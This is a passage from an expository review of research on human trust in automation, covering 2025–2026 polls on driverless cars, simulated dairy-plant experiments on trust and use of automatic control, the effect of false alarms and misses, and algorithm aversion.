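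| Poll | Respondents and dates | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop | 5,119 US adults, 17–23 February 2026 | How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car? | 23% at least somewhat comfortable, 71% not too or not at all |
| Batur and Pendyala | 8,567 US adults, February–March 2026 | How comfortable would you feel riding alone in an autonomous vehicle? | 25% somewhat or very comfortable |
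| YouGov | 1,112 US adult citizens, 1–5 May 2026 | How safe would you feel as a passenger in a driverless car? | 29% safe, 61% unsafe |
| YouGov | 5,168 British adults, 29 January 2026 | How willing would you be to be a passenger, if Britain allowed such cars? | 23% willing, 68% unwilling |
| Marist Poll | 1,542 US adults, 17–21 July 2025 | How likely would you be to try a self-driving taxi, if available? | 56% not very likely or not likely at all |

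Most people in both countries are wary, regardless of how the question is worded. They are least wary when asked about *trying* a taxi, perhaps because people will try something once that they would not want to depend on. The polls also differ in method and date, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The May poll by YouGov also bears on the idea that people choose automation when they trust it more than themselves. Asked which was currently safer to ride in, 72% chose a car they drove themselves and 8% a driverless car, while 9% saw no difference and 12% were unsure. Yet 32% said they definitely or probably would want to ride in a driverless car, and another 4% already had. Even if this 36% included all of the 29% who did not favour their own driving, at least about 7% of respondents thought their own driving safer and still wanted a ride or had taken one.

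People also named other advantages more often than safety. When YouGov asked how a driverless taxi might be better than one with a driver, 45% chose not having to tip, 40% availability at all hours, 34% the lack of social interaction and only 17% fewer accidents.

Some people also trust a driverless taxi in one respect and distrust it in another. The University of Southern California (USC) questioned 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County for its *LABarometer* survey between 20 February and 10 May 2026. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that 5% had used a driverless taxi service in the previous year, while 28% had used a service such as Uber or Lyft. Driverless vehicles were rated safe or very safe from harassment or crime by 23%, compared with 17% for rides with a driver. Among women, the figures were 21% and 13%. But only 9% considered driverless vehicles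 safe from crashes, the lowest rating for any means of transport in the survey.

A woman who fears an aggressive driver more than a software fault might therefore choose the driverless taxi even if she doesn't rate its driving highly. The USC researchers add that the low rating for crashes could reflect distrust of how other drivers react to the cars rather than of Waymo's technology.

People also have objections unrelated to trust. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that British people are more uncomfortable than other nationalities about riding in a driverless car, and that they fear job losses most. In YouGov's US poll, 59% of respondents named job losses for human drivers as a disadvantage of driverless taxis, the same share that named technical malfunctions. A better safety record would not persuade someone who avoids driverless taxis for the sake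 of taxi drivers.

### Trust in different levels of automation

Most of these polls ask about cars without a driver. From 2019 to 2025, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety asked about each level of automation separately, using the same definitions every year. About 2,000 licensed drivers took part each year, after watching a video that explained the levels. The researchers left out people who said they understood little or nothing about the technology, so the results describe drivers who felt reasonably informed.

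Respondents rated how much they would trust a vehicle with a given level of technology to avoid a crash, on a scale from "strongly trust" to "strongly distrust". Trust in partial automation (Level 2) rose over the period, while trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell. In 2025, 47.2% were extremely or very concerned about malfunctions at Level 2, and 80.6% at Level 5. The researchers suggest that news of driverless taxis passing stopped school buses and making illegal turns may have raised doubts, though they did not test this in the survey.

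If Wolf is right that trust leads to use, this trend should increase the use of partial automation. But partial automation still requires the driver to watch the road, and the survey cannot show whether the extra trust is deserved. The answers are also hard to interpret. A Level 2 car avoids crashes partly because its driver supervises it, so respondents who said they trusted the car may have been relying on their own alertness.

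Drivers in the same survey chose the level of automation they would be most comfortable owning if cost were no barrier. Among 316 people who answered both early and late in the period, 57.1% of those who first preferred Level 5 later chose a lower level, and 48.5% of those who first preferred no automation later chose a higher one. Random changes of mind would produce some of this apparent drift towards the middle, because people who start at either end of the scale can move in only one direction.

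Attitudes to a product can also move in the opposite direction from plans to use it. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that during 2026 Americans' impression of Waymo declined while their consideration of using it accelerated. An impression of a brand is broader than trust in its driving, but the divergence suggests that a poll about attitudes to a product may not predict plans to use it.

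### People who have ridden and people who have not

People who have ridden in driverless cars feel much better about them than people who haven't. Bishop reports that in the Pew survey, 40% of those who had ridden in one would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of those who had not. Batur and Pendyala found that 72% of riders would feel comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of non-riders, and that riders were about three times as likely as non-riders to trust AI-powered transport as more reliable.

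People who are already comfortable with self-driving cars are more likely to ride in one, so a gap in comfort between riders and non-riders doesn't by itself show that a ride creates trust. In Batur and Pendyala's figures, out of 1,000 adults, about 70 had ridden and about 247 felt comfortable riding alone. If a ride never changed anyone's mind, the 70 riders would include 50 of the 247 comfortable people (20%) and 20 of the 753 others (just under 3%). Comfortable people would then need to be nearly eight times as likely as others to take a ride, and that difference alone would produce the whole gap between the 72% of riders and 21% of non-riders who felt comfortable.

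Other groups differ by similar amounts. Batur and Pendyala report that 18.1% of people with graduate degrees had ridden in a self-driving car, compared with 3.1% of those with some college education or an associate degree. The figures were 12.8% for people aged 25 to 44 and 1.1% for those aged 65 and over. Younger and more educated people also feel more comfortable with the cars. Self-selection therefore probably explains much of the gap, although a pleasant first ride may well explain some of it too.

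Whether people ride in driverless taxis depends on access as well as choice. In YouGov's May poll, only 19% of respondents believed that driverless taxis were available in their city or town, and 3% had ridden in one there. Most people who have never taken a driverless taxi have not turned one down, so low ridership is weak evidence of disuse.

It is also unclear who counts as having ridden in a self-driving car. Pew's figure is 5% of US adults, Batur and Pendyala's is 7%, and Gizmodo reports about one in ten from a Gallup survey. Some respondents may be counting trips in partially automated cars, where a person was still supposed to be driving.

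About 28% of the riders in Batur and Pendyala's survey did not say that they would feel comfortable riding alone, so people who have used a driverless car are not always at ease with it. Some may have lost their confidence during the ride, so this does not prove that they got in without trust. Three quarters of all respondents wanted a way to take manual control if something went wrong, and riders were just as likely to want this as other people, even though they reported much more trust. The wish for control that Wolf found in 2014 may therefore be a poor sign of distrust.

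Comparing places instead of riders avoids part of the selection problem, because few people decide where to live based on the taxis there. InsideEVs reports such a comparison from a survey by Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report. The survey had 2,081 respondents in March 2026, according to hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*. Among women living where Waymo operates, 56% were more concerned about the safety of the technology than about harassment or assault by human drivers, compared with 69% of women elsewhere. Seeing the cars every day may have reassured some of these women, but Waymo chose its cities, and their residents may have been more open to new technology from the start. Researchers could test this better by giving a first ride to randomly chosen people and surveying everyone before and after.

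## Laboratory experiments: choosing between manual and automatic control

In a laboratory, researchers can record both how much people trust a machine and whether they use it. The best-known experiments of this kind take place in a simulated dairy, where an operator chooses between running a pump by hand and leaving it to a computer.

### The simulated dairy

Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray used the dairy in the 1980s. Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt it in software and describes it in detail in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. Raw milk flows into a vat, and a pump sends it on through a heater. Milk that leaves the heater at 70 to 85 °C counts as pasteurized. Cooler milk returns to the vat, while hotter milk burns and goes to waste. The operator tries to pasteurize as much milk as possible without letting the vat run dry, because an empty vat shuts down the plant.

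The operator always controls the heating by hand, adjusting the flow and temperature of the steam. The pump has two modes. In manual mode the operator types in a target rate, and in automatic mode the software matches the pump's rate to the flow of incoming milk. The operator can switch modes freely, and the computer records the proportion of time the pump spends in automatic mode.

The experimenter can introduce faults in the pump and in its display. The pump may deliver exactly the requested rate, run 10% too fast or vary at random around the requested rate. Independently, the display may show the true rate, a rate 10% too high or one with random errors. This gives nine possible plants, only one of which works perfectly. Operators know that faults may occur but not which plant they have.

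After each run, operators rate the pump by marking 100-millimetre lines that go from "not at all" to "extremely high". On separate lines, they rate how much they trust the pump, how predictable it is, how far they can count on it and how far they believe it will cope with future situations.

### Muir and Moray's results

In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, Muir and Moray (1996) found that operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Similarly, a flickering display might make a driver doubt a steering system that is holding the lane well.

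Operators who distrusted one function of an automatic component also trusted its other function less, but their distrust did not spread to a separate component in the same plant. It is hard to know what drivers would regard as a single component. A driver who switches on steering and speed control with one button may think of them as one component, and distrust both when either fails.

Muir and Moray also report a high positive correlation between trust and use, as Wolf's claim predicts. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and did the work by hand when they distrusted it. They also monitored it less when they trusted it more, so in a partially automated car, the trust that led a driver to switch the system on might also lead the driver to watch it less.

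The evidence comes from very few people. Jieun Lee reports that the original sample was six male engineering students, who kept the pump in automatic mode only about 12% of the time. They still scored 97.3%, so leaving the automation off can't have lowered their score much and hardly counts as disuse.

### Muir's stages of trust

In 1994, Muir proposed that trust in a machine develops in the same order as trust between people in a long relationship. The operator first sees that the machine behaves consistently (predictability), then concludes that the machine as a whole can be relied on (dependability). The last stage is faith, the expectation that the machine will handle situations the operator has not yet seen.

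Muir and Moray tested this by checking which of the three ratings best predicted overall trust at different points in the operators' experience. Faith was the best predictor at first, then dependability and finally predictability, the reverse of the expected order.

In a replication published in 2021, Jieun Lee and colleagues recruited 12 male students in Japan and analysed the data from nine, because the other three had let the plant shut down. Dependability was the best predictor of trust at every point. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, ran two more experiments, one of them with engineering students. Dependability was again the best predictor at first, and predictability and faith followed later. None of these experiments supported either Muir's proposed order or the order found in 1996.

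FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the outcome of the 2021 study as "failed". That verdict concerns how trust develops. None of the replication's five hypotheses dealt with the link between trust and use. Muir and Moray had also found that ratings of the pump's competence predicted trust better than ratings of its responsibility (how well it did its job within the plant). In the replication, responsibility was the better predictor in eight of the nine plants, but the two ratings were so closely correlated that this difference may mean little.

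The case for dependability is also weak. Participants were asked "To what extent can you count on the pump to do its job?", which is close to asking whether they trust the pump. In the 2021 replication, their answers accounted for between 86% and 92% of the variation in overall trust, about as much as we would expect if people treated the two questions as the same. With nine people and three overlapping ratings, one or two unusual participants could also change which rating best predicts trust.

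### Trust and use in the replications

The replications were designed to test other ideas, but they also measured trust and use. Jieun Lee reports results for the 2021 replication and for a later one with engineering students. The later one draws partly on the work of Long and colleagues, so it is not independent of that work.

| | Muir and Moray | 2021 replication | Engineering students |
|---|---|---|---|
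| People analysed | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Time in automatic mode | 12% | 64% | 27% |
| Correlation between trust and use | High | 0.31 | 0.09, not significant |

A correlation of 0.31 corresponds to about a tenth of the variation in use. It comes from 324 runs by only nine people. Three of them always used manual control and three always used automatic, so for those six the correlation can reflect only lasting differences between people, not changes in mode as their trust rose or fell.

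Average trust was about 79 out of 100 in both replications, yet one group used automatic mode more than twice as much as the other. Trusting the pump was not enough to make the engineering students keep it on automatic. They said they trusted it in 75 of 90 plant sessions but left it on automatic only about a quarter of the time.

The faulty displays test the effect of trust on use more directly, because they can change trust without changing what the pump delivers. In the 2021 replication, average trust was 83 with an accurate display and 75 with a randomly wrong one, while time in automatic mode fell only from 65% to 63%. Among the engineering students, trust fell by about nine points and use by about four percentage points. Neither fall in use was statistically significant. The test is imperfect because a wrong display also makes manual control harder, giving operators a reason to avoid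 both modes.

These results partly support Muir and Moray's finding about harmless faults. Among the engineering students, the randomly wrong display lowered trust but had no significant effect on the score. A pump that ran 10% too fast cut the score from about 90% to 84% but did not significantly lower overall trust. The students seem to have judged the pump more by its display than by the fault's effect on their output.

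### How trust falls and recovers

John Lee and Neville Moray used the same kind of plant to follow trust over time. In the first of four experiments in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), the effects of both brief and continuing faults extended over several trials. According to Jieun Lee's summary of the 1992 research, trust was lowest when a fault first appeared and could recover while the fault continued, but did not return to its earlier level.

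Lee and Moray described these changes in 1992 with a time-series equation, which predicts each value partly from earlier ones. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, list what goes into it: the present fault and performance, together with recent values of trust, performance and fault size. In general form, an equation of this kind is:

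*T*(*t*) = *φT*(*t* − 1) + *a*₀*P*(*t*) + *a*₁*P*(*t* − 1) + *b*₀*F*(*t*) + *b*₁*F*(*t* − 1) + *e*(*t*)

*T*(*t*) is trust in the current trial, measured from the operator's usual level, and *T*(*t* − 1) is trust in the trial before. *φ* is the share of trust, or distrust, that carries over from one trial to the next. *P* is the plant's performance, also measured from its usual level, and *F* is the size of the fault. *a*₀ and *a*₁ are the effects of current and previous performance, and *b*₀ and *b*₁ are the effects of current and previous faults. Researchers estimate all four from the data. Since a fault lowers trust, *b*₀ is negative. *e*(*t*) covers everything else that affects trust in that trial.

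Gao and Lee used a carry-over of 0.5, which had fitted earlier data well. Suppose that an operator's usual trust is 80, that a fault immediately takes off 20 points and that the other terms are zero. If the fault lasts one trial, trust falls to 60 and then recovers to 70, 75 and 77.5 over the next three trials. If the fault continues, trust falls to 60, 50 and 45, and approaches 40.

The performance terms can explain why trust sometimes recovers during a fault. An operator who learns to work around the problem produces more milk, and the better performance raises trust. The equation is worse at explaining permanent damage to trust. In the equation, trust always returns to its usual level once the fault has gone and performance is back to normal, but the operators' trust apparently stayed lower.

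The equation goes back only one trial because Lee and Moray found that adding earlier trials did not improve the fit (Raeth and Reising, 1998, *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*). A fault from three trials ago still affects the prediction because it influenced how much the operator trusted the system in the previous trial.

### Trust compared with self-confidence

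From the way operators responded to faults, Lee and Moray suggested that the choice of control depends on self-confidence as well as trust. According to Gao and Lee, the model they published in 1994 predicts use from the difference between the two, together with previous use and the operator's individual bias. In simplified form:

*U*(*t*) = *ρU*(*t* − 1) + *k*[*T*(*t*) − *S*(*t*)] + *B* + *e*(*t*)

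*U* is the share of time in automatic mode, *T* is trust and *S* is self-confidence. *ρ* measures how strongly operators stick to what they did in the previous trial, and *k* measures how strongly they respond to the difference between trust and self-confidence. *B* is an operator's lasting preference for automatic or manual control, and *e* is the part of use the model does not explain.

In John Lee's 1992 dissertation, a model of this type accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in the use of three automatic controllers. The model also described operators' choices in another experiment with different faults, and the personal biases matched the operators' general attitudes towards automation.

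Those percentages describe the whole model, not trust alone. If one operator always leaves the controller on and another always leaves it off, previous use and personal bias can predict both operators' choices perfectly, even if trust has no effect. The results are good evidence that trust and self-confidence help to predict the choice when combined with previous use and personal bias, but they don't show how much trust contributes to the prediction.

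Gao and Lee looked more closely at habit, using data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange-juice plant. These operators usually spent a whole trial in one mode. To reproduce this, they made the operator in their simulation switch to automatic control only when trust exceeds self-confidence by a certain margin, and return to manual control only when trust falls below self-confidence by the same margin.

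They set the margin at 0.27, on a scale where full capability is 1. An operator with self-confidence of 0.60 would therefore turn the automation off only when trust fell below 0.33, and turn it back on only when trust rose above 0.87. Between those values, the operator would stay in whichever mode they were already using. A driver might likewise leave lane centring on because it was already on, even while trusting it less than their own steering.

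The simulation accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in the four conditions. In one condition, removing the margin cut this from 79% to 6%. Gao and Lee chose the settings partly by searching for values that fitted these data, so the high percentages don't show how well the simulation would predict the behaviour of new people. The drop to 6% still strongly suggests that a simple moment-to-moment comparison of trust with self-confidence does not describe how these operators behaved.

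The engineering students in Jieun Lee's thesis also fit the simple comparison poorly. They used automatic mode 31% of the time in the 33 plant sessions where they rated their trust above their self-confidence, and 25% of the time in the 49 sessions where they rated self-confidence higher. The difference is in the expected direction but small. One reason may be that trust and self-confidence tended to rise together, with a correlation of 0.59 during the experimental sessions. Convenience also mattered. Four of the five students who used automatic control in these sessions prioritized convenience over a high score.

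Trust may also matter more with machines than with people. In two process-control experiments, *The dynamics of trust* (2000) compared automation with human partners and found that trust was linked to how operators allocated tasks in both cases, but less strongly with human partners. With people, operators' choices also depended on how trustworthy they thought their partner considered them.

### Tests with harder tasks

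Patton (2023) notes in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* that, in a small body of earlier research, people's choice of whether to switch automation on seemed to depend on their trust and self-confidence but not on the difficulty of the task. One might expect people to hand over more work as a task becomes harder, so Patton ran three experiments to find out why difficulty seemed to have no effect.

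In the first experiment, participants managed a simulated warehouse while doing a second task. They used the automation more when their trust was high and their self-confidence low. Making the work harder changed neither their use of the automation nor their self-confidence. If difficulty affects use by lowering self-confidence, the harder version may not have been hard enough to have that effect.

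Patton's second experiment used a task of detecting hostile ships, with four levels of difficulty. This time, use of the automation differed between the easiest and hardest levels. Use was also related to trust and self-confidence, but participants rated these only at the end, by which time using the automation could have changed their trust in it. In the third experiment, which used the same task, both perceived workload and changes in the difference between trust and self-confidence influenced use. A driver may therefore turn on an assistance system because a road feels demanding, even if their trust in the system has not changed.

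US Army researchers found a weaker role for trust. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports a study of 17 military aviators, conducted between April 2024 and July 2025. In a computer simulation, the aviators had to monitor systems, handle communications, track a target and manage resources, all at once. They could automate any task themselves, or accept a prompt to do so when their performance dropped. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes, two with automation that was 70% reliable and two with automation that was 90% reliable.

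Before the trials, the aviators answered a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust technology. After each trial, they completed a checklist about their trust in this automation. Neither measure predicted how long they left the automation on, whether they switched it on themselves or whether they accepted prompts. They also did not use the more reliable version significantly more than the less reliable one.

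The type of task mattered much more. Across 68 trials, aviators chose to automate resource management in 59 and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high. Scores rose by about one point for every extra 10% of the time that the automation was on. Some of the aviators who left it off would therefore probably have scored higher with it on, and their trust ratings did not explain why they left it off.

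This is evidence against using a general trust score to predict behaviour, but it does not rule out a link between trust and use. With 17 people, a simple correlation between a personal trait and use would have to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. The aviators rated their trust once per trial rather than once per task, so their ratings could not separate trust in the tracking automation from trust in the communications automation. Ranes and colleagues also did not measure self-confidence, so they could not test Lee and Moray's comparison.

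### What students and invented plants cannot show

In most of these studies, experimenters controlled the faults rather than trust. If a pump fails and the operator switches to manual control, the operator may have lost trust in the automation or may have reacted directly to the falling output. The correlation between trust and use would be similar in both cases. Experiments that change trust without changing performance are a better test of whether trust affects use, and the faulty displays had only small effects on use.

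Simulated plants also put participants in little danger. Lee and See's definition of trust requires vulnerability, but a student who burns the milk in a simulation loses little more than points. Jieun Lee notes that participants knew they were safe, and the Japanese replications paid no bonus for good performance, unlike the 1996 research. A driver deciding whether to let a car steer beside a lorry has far more to lose, and might need to trust the system more before using it or watch it more closely afterwards.

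The operators also differ from ordinary drivers. Most were students, many of them male engineers, and they practised for hours before the main experiment. Pak, Rovira and colleagues (2017) warn in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* that earlier results may not carry over to consumer technology. Professional experience may matter too. Jieun Lee contrasts the students with rail operators. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) found in *Understanding Is Key* that predictability was important to rail operators' trust.

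Faults were also far more common in the dairy, where eight of the nine plants had one, than in a car, which may work for months without an obvious failure. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the overtrust that can develop during a long period of success. They also cannot represent people who refuse to try a system at all, because everyone in the dairy had to practise with the automatic pump during training.

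## Laboratory experiments: why people ignore useful alarms and advice

In the simulated dairy, automation took over a job that the operator could also do by hand. Many other systems only give information. A collision warning leaves the braking to the driver, and a decision aid offers an answer that the person can accept or reject. People often respond late to such help or reject it, even when it would improve their results. Distrust explains some of this, but people also have good reason to doubt many alarms.

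### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that danger occurs in 1 of every 1,000 situations, and that an alarm sounds in 99% of dangerous situations and 1% of safe ones. A million situations then include 1,000 dangers, and the alarm sounds for 990 of them. It also sounds in 9,990 of the 999,000 safe situations. Only 990 of the 10,980 alarms, or about 9%, are true. If *p* is the probability of danger, *h* the share of dangers that set off the alarm and *f* the share of safe situations that do so, the calculation is:

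share of alarms that are true = *ph* / [*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

The figure is low because danger is rare. If half of all situations were dangerous, 99% of the same system's alarms would be true.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) applied this reasoning to cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. They noted that engineers had already developed alarms with high detection rates and low false-alarm rates, but that collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of alarms would come before a real collision. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) made the same point about automated detectors in general and added that operators therefore often respond to warnings slowly or not at all.

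Designers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, which is the amount of evidence needed to trigger the alarm, but the system then misses more dangers. The table shows how the alarm in the example performs at different thresholds if the sensor's readings follow two bell curves of equal width, one for safe situations and one for dangerous ones.

| Threshold | False alarms per million situations | Dangers missed out of 1,000 | Share of alarms that are true |
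|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 49,950 | 1 | 2% |
| Low (the example above) | 9,990 | 10 | 9% |
| High | 999 | 59 | 49% |
| Very high | 100 | 175 | 89% |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better sensor can reduce both. Waiting can also help, because a system that warns later has more evidence, but the driver then has less time to react. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, calls this a fundamental trade-off in collision warning. Parasuraman and Riley blame much disuse on designers who set the threshold without considering how rare the danger is. The best threshold also depends on the person who hears the alarm. A 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods, cited by Dzindolet and colleagues, found that the most accurate setting for an alarm by itself does not always give the best results once a person has to act on it.

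A driver who thinks that most alarms are false may be right. In the example, a driver with perfectly calibrated trust would expect 9% of alarms to be true. Ignoring them all would still be a mistake, because an alarm raises the probability of danger from 0.1% to 9%. A driver who responds to every alarm responds needlessly about ten times for each real danger. That is worthwhile if the response is a glance at the road, but braking hard on a motorway ten times needlessly could cause more harm than it prevents. It can therefore be sensible to look before braking, even though this slows the response.

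### Responding to alarms and relying on silence

An alarm also gives information when it is silent. Joachim Meyer drew attention to this in 2001 and 2004 by distinguishing two responses, which Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014) define in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*. Compliance is the tendency to act when an alert calls for action, and reliance is the tendency not to act as long as there is no alert. This sense of "reliance" is narrower than Lee and See's, so "responding to alarms" and "relying on silence" are clearer terms.

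In the example, an alarm is true only 9% of the time, but silence is wrong only about once in 99,000 situations. A driver who reasoned perfectly would doubt the alarms and relax completely between them. If all drivers reasoned this way, false alarms would weaken only their response to alarms, and misses would weaken only their reliance on silence.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students at the University of Illinois. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while they watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the needle left its safe range. Each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and half of the trials included a failure on the gauge.

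One group had no aid, and another had a spoken alarm that was always right. For the other two groups, the alarm was right in 60% of trials. In one of these groups, it sounded for all 40 failures but also in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. In the other, it never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
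|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (*d*′, higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average time to report a failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Average time to respond to a true alarm | no alarm | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

Misses had the effect Meyer's distinction predicts. Students whose aid missed failures responded to its alarms as quickly as students with a perfect aid, because both aids' alarms were always true. But they relied less on their aid's silence. When it was correctly silent, they agreed that nothing was wrong 82% of the time, compared with 92% for students whose aid gave false alarms.

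False alarms had a wider effect. The students responded more slowly to true alarms but still went along with 93% of them, which suggests that they checked the gauge before answering. They also went along with 35% of the false alarms. The aid in this group never missed a failure, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. They seem to have kept looking at it anyway, because they did badly on the joystick task even before any alarm. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for students whose aid missed failures and between 98 and 131 for those with a perfect aid or none. The difference between 243 and 182 could be due to chance, since each group had only about eight people.

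Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may have damaged trust in the aid as a whole because they are noticeable. A person hears a false alarm immediately but may not discover a miss until the trial ends, if at all. The experiment recorded behaviour but not ratings of trust, so it could not test this explanation.

In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) measured trust and made false alarms and misses equally noticeable. Their 68 participants monitored simulated drones using a collision-avoidance aid. Both kinds of error lowered trust by similar amounts but had opposite effects on behaviour. People responded to alarms more often when the aid was prone to misses, and relied on the absence of an alarm more often when it was prone to false alarms.

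This makes it hard to predict behaviour from a single trust score. Two drivers might each rate their car's collision warning 4 out of 10 for trust, one because it sounds for parked cars and the other because it once failed to sound. The first might brake late after a true alarm, while the second might brake promptly but watch the traffic more closely.

Trust scores can also vary when a system's overall reliability stays the same. *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, a thesis that used a simulated agricultural vehicle, found that people gave lower ratings of trust and reliability when the collision-avoidance system's errors were more recent. Like the drone experiment, it found that people relied on the system differently depending on whether its errors were false alarms or misses.

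False alarms are not always worse than misses. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, asked student pilots to steer while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would come within three miles. Two experiments used different alert thresholds, but the alert made 20 errors in 80 events in each.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
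| Conflicts detected | 36 of 46 (78%) | 42 of 46 (91%) |
| False alerts | 10 of 34 (29%) | 16 of 34 (47%) |
| Share of alerts that were true | 78% | 72% |

With the low threshold, pilots complied less with the alerts but steered better and judged conflicts more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that designers can be justified in accepting more false alarms to avoid misses. One likely reason the results differ from those of the gauge experiment is that false alerts occurred in 47% of safe situations here, compared with 80% in the gauge experiment.

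Their conclusion may not apply to real roads, because more than half of the events in the experiment were real conflicts. If only 1 event in 1,000 were a conflict, about 3 in 1,000 alerts would be true with the high threshold and about 2 in 1,000 with the low one. Few drivers would keep responding to warnings that were so rarely true, and in a real car they could switch them off.

It also matters whether drivers can understand a false alarm. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguish random alarms, which drivers cannot interpret, from unnecessary ones, which sound in situations that the system classes as hazardous but the driver does not. A warning about a car that is already turning out of the way is unnecessary, but the driver can see what set it off. In Lee and See's terms, the driver can learn something about the system's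 process from such a warning, while a random beep suggests only that the system is faulty.

Researchers have also tried alarms with an intermediate level that means "maybe". In Wickens and Colcombe's first experiment, pilots with such an alarm responded faster when steering was easy but more slowly when it was hard, and their two experiments together showed no overall benefit. Telling people how trustworthy an alarm is may work better. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and others in which this reduced the "cry wolf" effect, the tendency to ignore alarms after false ones.

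### Rejecting an aid that makes fewer mistakes

People sometimes reject an aid even after learning that it outperforms them. In the camouflaged-soldier experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, students saw about 200 photographs for three quarters of a second each. They recorded whether they had seen a soldier and how sure they were, then saw the answer from a computer aid they knew as a contrast detector. At the end, some students learned how many errors they and the aid had made.

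The students then chose whether their own answers or the aid's would count in ten randomly selected trials, and they earned 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer. Of the students who had learned that the aid was far more accurate, 81% still chose their own answers. In a related experiment from 1999, 67% of students made the same choice even though the aid had made half as many errors as they had.

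The students lost little money by rejecting the aid. If a student was wrong on 20% of the photographs and the aid on 10%, choosing the aid would have raised the expected reward from $4.00 to $4.50. Some students may have preferred to be paid for their own work, even if they earned 50 cents less, which fits the written comments about fairness. People might choose differently if a mistake could injure them, so the 81% is not a good estimate of how many drivers would reject a better system.

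The timing of the advice also seems to matter. In a similar experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, students saw the aid's answer before giving their own, and knew that the aid was 60%, 75% or 90% accurate. On an error scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, they scored 0.13 when the aid was right and 0.27 when it was wrong, regardless of how reliable it was. The students were therefore more prone to follow wrong advice than to ignore right advice.

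Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that seeing an aid's answer first encourages misuse, while seeing it afterwards leads to disuse. But the experiments measured misuse through answers to individual photographs and disuse through a single choice about money. Some students who turned down the aid's answers for the reward might still have used them if they had seen them before answering.

What people say about aids can also differ from how they use them. *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids* (Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues, 2002) reports three experiments with nearly 275 students that compared automated aids with human helpers. The students said they favoured the automated aids, but their performance showed that they were more likely to disuse them than human help. The researchers explain this with a "perfect automation" schema, in which people expect machines to be almost faultless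 and so give more weight to a machine's mistakes than to a person's. A questionnaire completed before the first mistake would then predict use poorly.

The same research group tested the effect of explaining mistakes in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003). Students in three studies initially considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance even when the aid did not deserve them, so it helped students who would have rejected a good aid but harmed those who should have rejected a bad one.

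An explanation can do better if it helps people tell which answers to doubt. Telling them only that all systems make mistakes gives them nothing to act on. For example, knowing the limits of the radar helps a driver using adaptive cruise control tell when to doubt the system.

### Losing confidence in algorithms

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found a similar pattern in forecasting, which they named algorithm aversion in 2015. Participants in five studies made predictions such as how well students would do in a business-school programme. Some first saw a statistical algorithm make forecasts, some saw a person do so, and others saw both or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or a person's.

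People who had seen the algorithm perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. They also lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. The experiment gives some support to Wolf's claim, since confidence and use fell together. It also shows a danger in letting people learn from experience, because a few visible mistakes can shape their trust more than a better average record, which is harder to see.

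Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported nearly the opposite in 2019. Across six experiments, ordinary people generally relied more on advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from people. In one experiment, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and could then revise their guess. On average, they moved 45% of the way towards advice labelled as an algorithm's and 30% of the way towards identical advice labelled as other people's.

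The two sets of results probably differ because the participants who guessed weights had not watched the algorithm fail and were comparing it with another person's advice. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. The students Dzindolet tested also trusted the aid at first, but turned against it after they had seen it make mistakes and had to choose between its judgment and their own.

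Expertise can also lead to disuse. Logg and colleagues found that professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result.

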